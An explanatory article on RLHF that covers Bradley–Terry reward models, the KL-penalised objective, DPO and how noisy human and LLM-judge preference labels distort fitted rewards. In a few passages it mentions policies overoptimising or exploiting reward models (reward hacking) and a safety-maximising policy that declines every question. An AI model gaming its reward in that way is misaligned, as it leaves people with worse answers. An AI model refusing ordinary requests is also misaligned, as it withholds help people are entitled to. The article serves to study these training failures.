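# Noisy human preference labels, reward models and KL-regularised alignment

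## From pairwise judgements to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as clarity, tact and good organisation. People can usually say which of two answers has more of such a quality, so developers collect these choices and convert them into a numerical score that a training algorithm can maximise. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, now treats it as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. The other parts are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Lambert notes that, compared with fine-tuning on examples, preference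 training often has noisier data and a reward that is only a proxy for what developers want.

Noise here means that two people can disagree about which of two answers is better, or one person can choose differently on different days. This happens most often when the answers are about equally good. Everything later in the training process depends on these judgements.

### From a choice to a score

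Developers start with a language model that already answers questions. They give it a prompt, sample two different responses and show both to an annotator, who picks the better one. This choice is recorded as a preference label. In its basic form, the label holds a single bit of information: it records which response the annotator preferred, but not how close the decision was.

Developers then fit a reward model to a large set of these labels. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers often build it from the language model itself, adding a final layer that outputs this number (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

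Getting from choices to numbers requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a true score r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its input is the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

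Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Responses A and B both explain the scattering of light correctly and differ only in a turn of phrase, and A's true reward is 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 525 of a thousand annotators would pick A and 475 would pick B. This pair is a near tie, meaning that its true reward gap is close to zero, and a single label on it is little better than a coin toss. The 475 need not have been careless, because the model predicts that much disagreement even without mistakes. Real annotators may add slips and misreadings on top of it. Response C, by contrast, garbles the physics and scores 2 below A, so A would be preferred to C 88% of the time.

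To fit the reward model, developers minimise the logistic loss, which for each label is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Here "log" is the natural logarithm. If the reward model puts A ahead of C by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when it disagrees. For a fitted gap of 0.1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74, so the loss hardly depends on the label. However, each label also pushes the two scores apart, and the size of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. A label that confirms a gap of 2 gives a push of 0.12, while one that confirms a gap of 0.1 gives a push of 0.475, about four times as large. With many labels on the near tie, this does no harm, because pushes in the two directions cancel exactly when the fitted gap reaches 0.1. With only one or two labels, they may not cancel.

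The labels determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so scores of 3.1 and 3.0 imply the same 52.5% win rate as scores of 103.1 and 103.0. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and such functions predict identical preferences. Because that amount can vary between prompts, scores of 5 on one question and 3 on another don't show that the first answer is better. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, which doesn't change the predicted preferences. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score would raise A's predicted win rate over C from 88% to 98%.

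The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each response has one true score for everybody. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that annotators may disagree because they want different things, in which case fitting a single score is closer to holding an election than to measuring a quantity. They show that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can take any value, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. So a fitted gap still means something when tastes differ, but it describes a particular population of annotators and pool of rival responses. On that reading, the "true" gap is the one that unlimited labels from the same population would produce. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent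 projects keep only the majority verdict on each pair, so their datasets record a 525-to-475 split and an 880-to-120 split identically.

### From a score to a policy

The second half of the process changes the language model. Researchers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, written π(y | x). The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. Training consists of sampling responses from the policy, scoring them with the reward model and adjusting the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective is

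maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score, where E means an average over training prompts x and the responses y that the policy generates. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produced. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly divergence is penalised, so a smaller β permits larger changes. Notation varies. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write η for this coefficient, and Halpern and colleagues write β for its inverse, so in their survey a larger β means a weaker penalty.

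One reason to keep the policy close to the starting model is that the reward model is reliable only on text like the responses annotators judged, which came from that model or one like it. On other text its scores are extrapolations, and a policy can raise them while its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Another reason is to preserve variety. With no penalty, the best policy under the objective gives the single highest-scoring response every time. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, where the policy that maximises it tends to decline every question. They also use a toy distribution with several clusters and a reward that increases to the right. As the penalty coefficient falls towards zero, the trained distribution shifts towards higher reward and loses its original structure.

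The objective has an exact solution, and much of what follows depends on it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The new probability of a response is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(score/β), then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook.

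To prove that π* is optimal for a single prompt, we divide the objective by β and write out the divergence, which gives the average of r/β − log π + log π_ref over the policy's responses. By the definition of π*, r/β + log π_ref equals log π* + log Z(x), so this average is log Z(x) minus the divergence of π from π*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

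For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

The undetermined constant in the scores cancels here too, so it does not affect the policy. The learned scores change the odds between A and B only through the reward gap divided by β. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its score.

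Developers don't compute this solution directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. They approximate it by reinforcement learning, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward for each sampled response is its score minus β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. A real run stops after a limited number of steps and a network cannot represent every distribution, so π* is best understood as the target of training rather than a description of the finished model. Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models adjusted β during training. It set a target for the divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy had drifted too far and lowered it when the policy had drifted too little, by at most 2% per step. Later practice has mostly returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

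Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the same solution without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for π* to express the score of a response as β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry probability of a label can be written in terms of the two policies alone. Developers can then train the policy to predict the labels, using the same kind of logistic loss and no sampling during training. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. It keeps the same β and the same assumption about annotators, and errors in the labels affect the policy directly.

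### Learned rewards and KL penalties in 2026

For mathematics, code and other tasks with a checkable result, many developers have replaced the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt for that model could be checked by a program, so its developers could avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

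Few people would know how to write a program that grades a letter of condolence. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of reward separately, keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model and grew as the prompts became more open-ended. Training with a verifier levelled off whatever the prompts. Gains in mathematics and code barely depended on either choice. The experiments covered several reward models and model families, but they used small models and runs of 20 to 27 GPU-hours, so the results are only suggestive for the largest systems.

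*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, ends with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly available reward model. Other recipes keep the preference labels but change the network that learns from them. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its evaluation as text, often after some reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains one partly on human preference data. It chooses this type over Bradley–Terry models, citing earlier findings that generative reward models generalise better and lower the risk that the policy exploits flaws in the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same approach to compare every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the generative model learns from preference pairs through a log-sigmoid loss, much like the one above. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, conventional reward models and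 generative ones, because the conventional models give steadier signals but are easier to exploit. DeepSeek-V4 departs furthest from the classical method. It uses no scalar reward model. Instead, the language model being trained judges responses against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. This reduces the opportunity for label noise, though the model's own judgements can also be wrong.

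Recent training recipes have moved away from the KL penalty more than from the learned reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. GLM-5 drops it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) lists five training runs without it. Lambert reports that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to K3 models have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In his group's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe left it out. He connects the trend to verifiable rewards, which are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models.

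The KL penalty is still used with learned rewards. The RLHF experiments in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) set its coefficient β to 0.01 and 0.02, and Lambert gives a fixed value of 0.05 for open-instruct, a public training codebase. These values mean little unless the scale of the rewards is known, because dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the solution as multiplying β by ten. The adversarial-robustness experiments standardise the rewards first.

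A noisy reward remains unsafe when the penalty is removed. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the response with the highest fitted score, however small its margin. Actual runs stop well before that, and Lambert notes that training on a policy's own samples tends to keep it near its starting point even with no explicit penalty. The closed-form solution therefore applies directly to penalised runs and to unpenalised runs only as a limiting case.

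The two good explanations of the blue sky have a true gap of 0.1, but a reward model fitted to a handful of labels might put it at 0.5 or −0.3. The formula for π* has no term for uncertainty about a score, so the fitted gap enters the exponential with all its error. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap can shift a large amount of probability. If the fitted gap between two close responses is mostly error, a policy trained with a weak penalty could therefore shift a large amount of probability because of that error.

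## How consistent human preference labels are

Real preference labels can contain more disagreement than the 525-to-475 split that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for the two explanations of the blue sky. Researchers estimate this disagreement by having two people judge the same pair, having one person judge it twice, or running software that flags suspicious labels. The resulting percentages aren't interchangeable, because people contradict each other and themselves for different reasons.

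### Four things called noise

An annotator may misread an answer or click the wrong button, but would correct the slip on a second look. Mistakes caused by a lack of expertise are more persistent. Someone who can't follow either of two proofs may pick the one with tidier formatting, and may do the same next week. Two annotators can also consistently disagree without either making a mistake, because one wants short answers and the other wants thorough ones. An annotator may also have no settled preference and choose only because the form requires it.

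Survey researchers have studied unsettled preferences for sixty years. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no attitude on the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A constructed preference can still be informative, because the considerations behind it may be real.

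The Bradley–Terry model can represent inconsistent choices through the size of the reward gap. If someone picks A 75% of the time, the gap is 1.1, and if they choose at random, it is zero. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this works for many constructed preferences, but object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from an absent one, or from choices that follow irrelevant features such as wording or the order of the responses. Choices that follow wording are the most troublesome because they bias the labels in the same direction, so collecting more labels won't cancel the bias.

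No single measurement separates the four kinds of noise:

| Measurement | Slips | Lack of expertise | Stable disagreement | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people judge the same pair | Detects | Detects, unless both make the same mistake | Detects | Detects |
| One person judges the same pair twice | Detects | Misses mistakes that the person repeats | Misses | Detects |
| One person judges reworded or reordered versions | Detects some | Misses mistakes that the person repeats | Misses | Detects choices that follow wording or order |
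| Comparison with a verified answer | Detects | Detects | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Agreement between two people can fall for any of the four reasons, so a low figure doesn't identify the cause. Asking one person twice narrows the possibilities, but Ghafouri and colleagues emphasise that it can't show whether annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may still be perfectly consistent. Researchers need interviews or comparisons between groups to discover the difference.

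### Agreement between annotators

It is natural to read 68% agreement as a 32% error rate, but this is wrong even in the simplest case. Suppose that one response in every pair is clearly better, and that each annotator independently records the wrong one with probability ε, the flip rate. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

With a flip rate of 20%, two independent annotators are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Conversely, an agreement rate A of at least 50% corresponds to a flip rate of (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

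This conversion assumes that every pair has a clear winner. On the near tie about the blue sky, two annotators who make no errors would agree only 50.1% of the time. Even with a true gap of 2, where 88% of annotators prefer the better response, they would agree only 79% of the time. In general, if the Bradley–Terry model gives A a win probability p, flips at rate ε change the recorded probability to q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and agreement is q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of about 68% could therefore come from a 20% flip rate on clear-cut pairs, a 10% flip rate on pairs with a gap of 2, or no flips at all on pairs with a gap of 1.4.

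The assumption that annotators err independently also matters. Annotators who share a habit, such as favouring long answers, agree more often without being more accurate. Two annotators who believe the same confidently stated falsehood will agree on the wrong answer.

Agreement rates need to be compared with what guessing would produce. Two people who choose between A and B with equal probability agree half the time, or a third of the time if a tie is an equally likely third choice. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so zero means chance agreement and one means perfect agreement.

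Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collects earlier figures on human agreement. Agreement was 81% on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, and 66% on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. A review of human evaluations of generated text found kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 on subjective tasks. If chance agreement is 50%, those kappas correspond to raw agreement of 65% to 80%, similar to the other two figures.

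If every pair had a clear winner, 81% agreement would imply a flip rate of 11%, and 66% would imply 22%. But Yagubyan's list does not give the rule used to count ties for either figure, and that rule alone can change chance agreement from a half to a third. The Chatbot Arena voters may also have judged closer pairs, so it isn't safe to conclude that they were less careful.

An average rate also hides this kind of variation within a dataset. If annotators always agree on half of the pairs and toss a coin on the rest, the dataset will show 75% agreement. So will a dataset in which every pair is clear and every label has a flip rate of just under 15%. In the first dataset, all the unreliable labels are on near ties. Noise that varies with the pair is called instance-dependent, and it is to be expected when developers sample both responses from the same language model. As Halpern and colleagues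 point out, such responses often express the same answer with different phrasing, order or length, so annotators will be asked about many pairs that barely differ.

### The same person, asked again

When the same person answers a question again, lasting differences of opinion between people don't affect the measurement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small study of this kind. Participants judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. For each question they saw two responses, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. They chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Lack of expertise matters less here than usual, because the instructions asked only which response they would prefer to receive.

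Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted a judgement as consistent if the participant preferred the same response both times, whatever the strength of the preference.

| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
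| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals come from applying Wilson's method, a standard choice for small samples, to the counts. They are probably too narrow, because the method treats the 75 comparisons as independent although they came from only ten people. Someone who pressed one of the five buttons at random on the second visit would choose the same side 40% of the time, and the lower end of the interval for slight preferences is barely above that. The 24 inconsistent judgements may include moves to "about the same" as well as reversals.

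Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, as we would expect if they mark near ties, but the evidence is weak. If the two groups were equally stable, samples of this size would still produce a gap of 15 points or more about one time in six.

For each participant, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences based on the stored facts, so the instability isn't simply a result of showing people nearly identical texts. But two very different answers can still be about equally useful. Some participants may also have had good reasons to change their minds. One had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day, and that question may look different three days later.

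Carelessness probably explains some of the inconsistency. The full study discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues, using data from other studies, argue that carelessness can't explain all of it, because inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items.

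In response to the retest, the researchers evaluated their models only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences. Their best model predicted 72.8% of these choices, which they describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. However, a predictor can exceed the retest rate, because its output is compared with one noisy choice, whereas a retest compares two noisy choices with each other. If every pair has a settled answer and errors are independent, a retest rate of 73.9% implies that about 15% of choices are wrong. A perfect predictor would then match about 85% of the labels, so the model may have more room to improve than the comparison with the retest rate suggests.

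### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for near-duplicate exchanges that the same person happened to score more than once. Their main source was PRISM, a public dataset from 2024 in which people talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency, and found 136 inconsistencies among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%.

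That percentage is hard to interpret. Of the 136 cases, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model. The others mostly compare scores for different answers, which a perfectly consistent person might score differently. The researchers therefore classified only the 44 exact repeats:

| Category | Cases | An example, with one person's scores |
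|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections are not good people: 63 and 85 |

The measurement artefacts are close to what this section calls slips. A reply that only repeats the prompt has plainly failed, so the person who rated it 47 probably didn't read it properly. The neutral reply about Kanye West is less clear-cut, because someone could see it as balanced one day and evasive another.

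The line between slips and non-attitudes is less convincing. The researchers classified each case by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, so the strong association between content and category is partly a result of the method. Someone who scored the same greeting 10 and 100 might have been careless or scoring the whole conversation rather than the reply. The matching covered the prompt, the response and the model, but not the earlier conversation. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that a non-attitude can produce the same scores as a very unstable constructed preference.

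The 44 cases also do not show how often people contradict themselves, because the classification leaves out exact repeats that received similar scores. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, reports 24,138 inconsistencies among 43,933 pairs, or 55%. This rate barely changes as the threshold rises from loosely similar prompts to identical ones, which suggests that the check matched prompts without matching responses. Neither 20% nor 55% is a sound estimate of human inconsistency, but the analysis does show that large reversals occur on identical material.

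PRISM scores are also ratings rather than preference labels. If someone scores A at 80 and B at 30, a 15-point change in either score leaves A ahead. If the scores are 80 and 75, the same change can reverse the order. Moderate instability in ratings therefore mainly reverses preferences between responses with similar scores, although a swing from 10 to 100 could reverse almost any comparison.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a language model were. To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person had scored both versions, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously while bypassing its safety systems. The average harm score was 80 for one version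 and 65 for the other.

Recruiting more annotators would average out random inconsistency, but it would only measure a shift in the average more precisely. The result depends on the two requests being equivalent, which a single researcher judged them to be. One version includes the words "ignoring alarms", which some people may reasonably consider more reckless than the other version's reference to suppressing automatic shutdown.

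The paper also reports that less consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others, and that removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, inconsistency isn't symmetric noise around a shared opinion. But this analysis measured inconsistency by comparing the spread of a person's scores within one topic, such as privacy, with the spread across random selections of that person's scores, rather than by using repeats. Someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious privacy violations could therefore count as inconsistent. The annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance. The paper leaves open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

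### Automated estimates of label noise

Most public datasets have few repeated judgements, which cost money to collect. Software can estimate label noise more cheaply. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags examples where a classifier confidently predicts a different label from the one in the dataset. They needed the estimates to decide how much data their training method should ignore.

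| Dataset | What the original labels record | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Human ratings of helpfulness | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings by GPT-4 | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Human choices between two responses | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Preferences between two Reddit comments, inferred from votes | 355,456 | 47.77% |

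Pan and colleagues present these figures as evidence that noise varies widely between datasets. But the three low figures come from labels that describe one response at a time, while the two high ones come from comparisons, so the labelling method may explain some of the difference.

The paper's reward models score each response separately and learn from yes-or-no labels. For the three rated datasets, these labels came from splitting the ratings at the median. The implementation appendix gives few details of the Cleanlab run, and the data description doesn't include how the comparisons in HH-RLHF and SHP were converted to labels. The obvious conversion would label every chosen response good and every rejected response bad. The HH-RLHF sample count of 321,600 fits this reading, since it is about twice the number of comparisons.

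This conversion can make correct labels look wrong. Suppose one prompt has two excellent answers, worth 9 and 8 out of 10, and another has two poor ones, worth 4 and 3. The annotators correctly choose the 9 and the 4. After conversion, the answer worth 8 is labelled "bad" and the answer worth 4 is labelled "good". A classifier that rates each answer on its quality will contradict both of these labels, so half of the labels will look like errors.

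We can also calculate the effect for an idealised dataset in which annotators always choose the better response and both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same quality distribution. A response at the 70th percentile beats its rival 70% of the time, so a classifier that sees it alone should predict "chosen", and will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all percentiles, the best possible classifier of this kind contradicts 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. Cleanlab counts only confident contradictions, which lowers the figure to between 11% and 17%, depending on whether we include its rescaling step.

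Real classifiers do worse than this ideal one, and the two responses to a prompt are often similar in quality, which makes it harder to predict from one response alone whether it won. If the classifier had no useful information, Cleanlab would estimate about 50% noise however good the labels were. Its estimate for SHP, 47.77%, is close to that.

This argument shows that scoring responses singly can inflate the estimated flip rates for comparisons. It doesn't show how much the estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP were inflated, and the labels in both datasets may well be noisy too. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were unpredictable reversals, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time, and no reward model could correctly predict more than 61% of held-out labels. A model that clearly exceeded this limit would rule out a 39% flip rate.

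The low figures also call for caution, because Cleanlab flags labels that are hard to predict and can miss a mistake that annotators make consistently enough for the classifier to learn. This matters particularly for UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from a language model.

### Whether language models give steadier labels

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators to judge responses, and can repeat each judgement as often as they like. Yagubyan gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality. When the judges scored the responses separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

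On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict for that pair. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate. It compares the judge only with itself, so it is not the ε defined earlier. It also differs from the probability that two runs disagree. That probability is 2f(1 − f) for a pair where a share f of the verdicts is in the minority, for the same reason as with two annotators. Averaged over the 29 pairs, it is between 14% and 24%, so two runs agree roughly 76% to 86% of the time.

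This looks more consistent than the 68% for people in the memory-use study, but the two figures come from different material, and the people had three days between judgements. In both cases, the average hides a lot of variation. About a quarter to a third of the pairs never produced a minority verdict, while eight of the 29 had more than 20% minority verdicts for each judge. The unstable pairs were mostly in coding, writing and reasoning.

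Some of the instability comes from random sampling when the model writes its verdict. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable next word each time, reduced the minority share to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining instability may not be random, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials, and a judge that tended to prefer the first response would also appear unstable.

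A judge whose verdicts vary little between identical runs can still be inconsistent in other ways. Yagubyan rewrote the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. This level of agreement is within the range for people on subjective tasks, even though one company made both models. The study is small, and its results may not apply to larger judge models or to pairs with an obvious winner.

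A consistent judge can also disagree often with people's choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, on the 291 pairs for which participants had expressed strong preferences. The model judged each pair in both orders and gave the same verdict for 226 of them (77.7%). On those 226, it matched the participant's choice 60.2% of the time. Always choosing the more common type of response would have matched 51.8%.

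Noise in the participants' choices can't plausibly explain this shortfall, since a perfect predictor might have matched about 85% of them. The judge systematically favoured responses written with stored personal facts, which its combined verdicts chose in 67.2% of comparisons, while participants preferred them in only 45.0%. The judge's stated confidence did little to identify its mistakes, averaging 77 out of 100 when it was right and 74 when it was wrong. Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote would not help much either. Yagubyan found that 11 trials were enough, on average, to recover a judge's 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, but that verdict can still differ from what participants prefer.

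Reward models show an even larger gap between consistency and accuracy. A fixed network gives the same text essentially the same score every time, so its test–retest agreement is close to 100%. But when its input included the stored facts, a Skywork reward model matched only 52.9% of the strong preferences. Always choosing the response written without the facts would have matched 55.0%. The model favoured the personalised response in 81.1% of comparisons. Without the facts in its input, it favoured that response in only 19.6% and still matched only 58.8% of the strong preferences.

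Labels from a judge with a steady bias can look cleaner than labels from people. The judge usually gives the same label when it repeats a comparison, and software such as Cleanlab will flag few of its labels because a classifier can learn the bias.

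## What a reward model learns from noisy comparisons

The logistic loss treats all preference labels alike, whether they came from a careful judgement, a slip or a habit. The harm an error does therefore depends mostly on whether the other labels cancel it or repeat it. The simplest case is noise that affects every pair equally, because we can calculate exactly what a reward model would learn from it.

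### Uniform flips

Suppose annotators choose between A and B as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and slips then reverse each label with probability ε. Write Δ for the true gap, r(A) − r(B). The earlier formula for the share of labels that favour A then becomes

q = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this formula to estimate flip rates from data, and notes that the rate is identifiable only below one half. This is because a flip rate of 80% with all the scores reversed predicts the same labels as a flip rate of 20% with the true scores.

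Ordinary training does not account for flipped labels. If A wins a share q of the labels on a pair, then with unlimited labels the fitted reward gap would be log(q / (1 − q)), the gap whose Bradley–Terry probability equals q. With a flip rate of 20% and a true gap of 2, A wins 73% of the labels instead of 88%, and the fitted gap is 0.99.

| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 20% flips | Fitted gap, temperature doubled |
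|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | Unlimited |

When a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, small reward gaps shrink to almost exactly 1 − 2ε times their true size, and large ones shrink proportionally more. With 20% flips, even a response that every annotator prefers loses a fifth of its comparisons, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

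The last column shows a different noise model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates less reliable annotators by dividing every gap by a temperature before applying the logistic function. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so annotators who were right about a pair 90% of the time become right 75% of the time. This has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β, and a developer could undo it by rescaling the scores.

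Rescaling the scores can't undo the effect of flipped labels, because flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. A true gap of 4 is 40 times as large as a gap of 0.1, but after 20% of the labels are flipped, it is only 22 times as large. If the developer stretched the scores until the large gap was 4 again, the small gap would become 0.18, almost twice its true value.

The ln 4 limit applies to a pair fitted on its own. When several responses are scored together, the gaps between neighbours must add up to the gap between the best and the worst, and after flips no set of scores can match every pair. For example, if three responses have true scores of 0, 2 and 4 and 20% of labels are flipped, the labels imply a gap of 0.99 between neighbours and 1.32 between the extremes, but the two neighbouring gaps add up to 1.97. If each pair has equally many labels, the best fit puts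 neighbours 0.79 apart and the extremes 1.58 apart. Uniform flips therefore make the Bradley–Terry model slightly wrong even when the annotators' underlying preferences obey it.

Uniform label flips preserve the order of the responses in the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analysed, where the fitted scores follow average win rates. The flips change every win rate w to ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which never reverses the order of two win rates.

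*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs to rank outputs reliably but needn't predict the comparison probabilities accurately. That is true if a developer only wants to pick the best of several responses, but the optimal policy under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

Reward models withstand a lot of random noise when the test pairs have a recognisable winner. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced half of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With simple two-way labels, this would amount to flipping 25% of them, but the comparison is rough because these labels were ordinal, recording more than which response won. Accuracy fell by more in the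 reasoning category and in Chat Hard, a set of more difficult conversational pairs.

### Near ties and the number of labels

Unlimited labels are a generous assumption, and near ties show how generous. Suppose n annotators judge the two good explanations of the blue sky, which have a true gap of 0.1. The expected share who choose A is 52.5%, an excess of 2.5 percentage points over an even split. The 95% margin of error on the observed share is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n). Setting the margin equal to the excess gives

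n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / (q − ½)²,

which is about 1,540 comparisons. Even then, the interval would still include 50% about half the time, and a developer who wanted to detect A's advantage in four experiments out of five would need roughly twice as many.

With a flip rate of 20%, the excess falls to 1.5 points and the requirement rises to about 4,270. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from comparisons, points out that a flip rate of ε multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2ε without making individual labels less variable. At ε = 0.2, the signal is 0.6 times as strong, so detecting it takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels.

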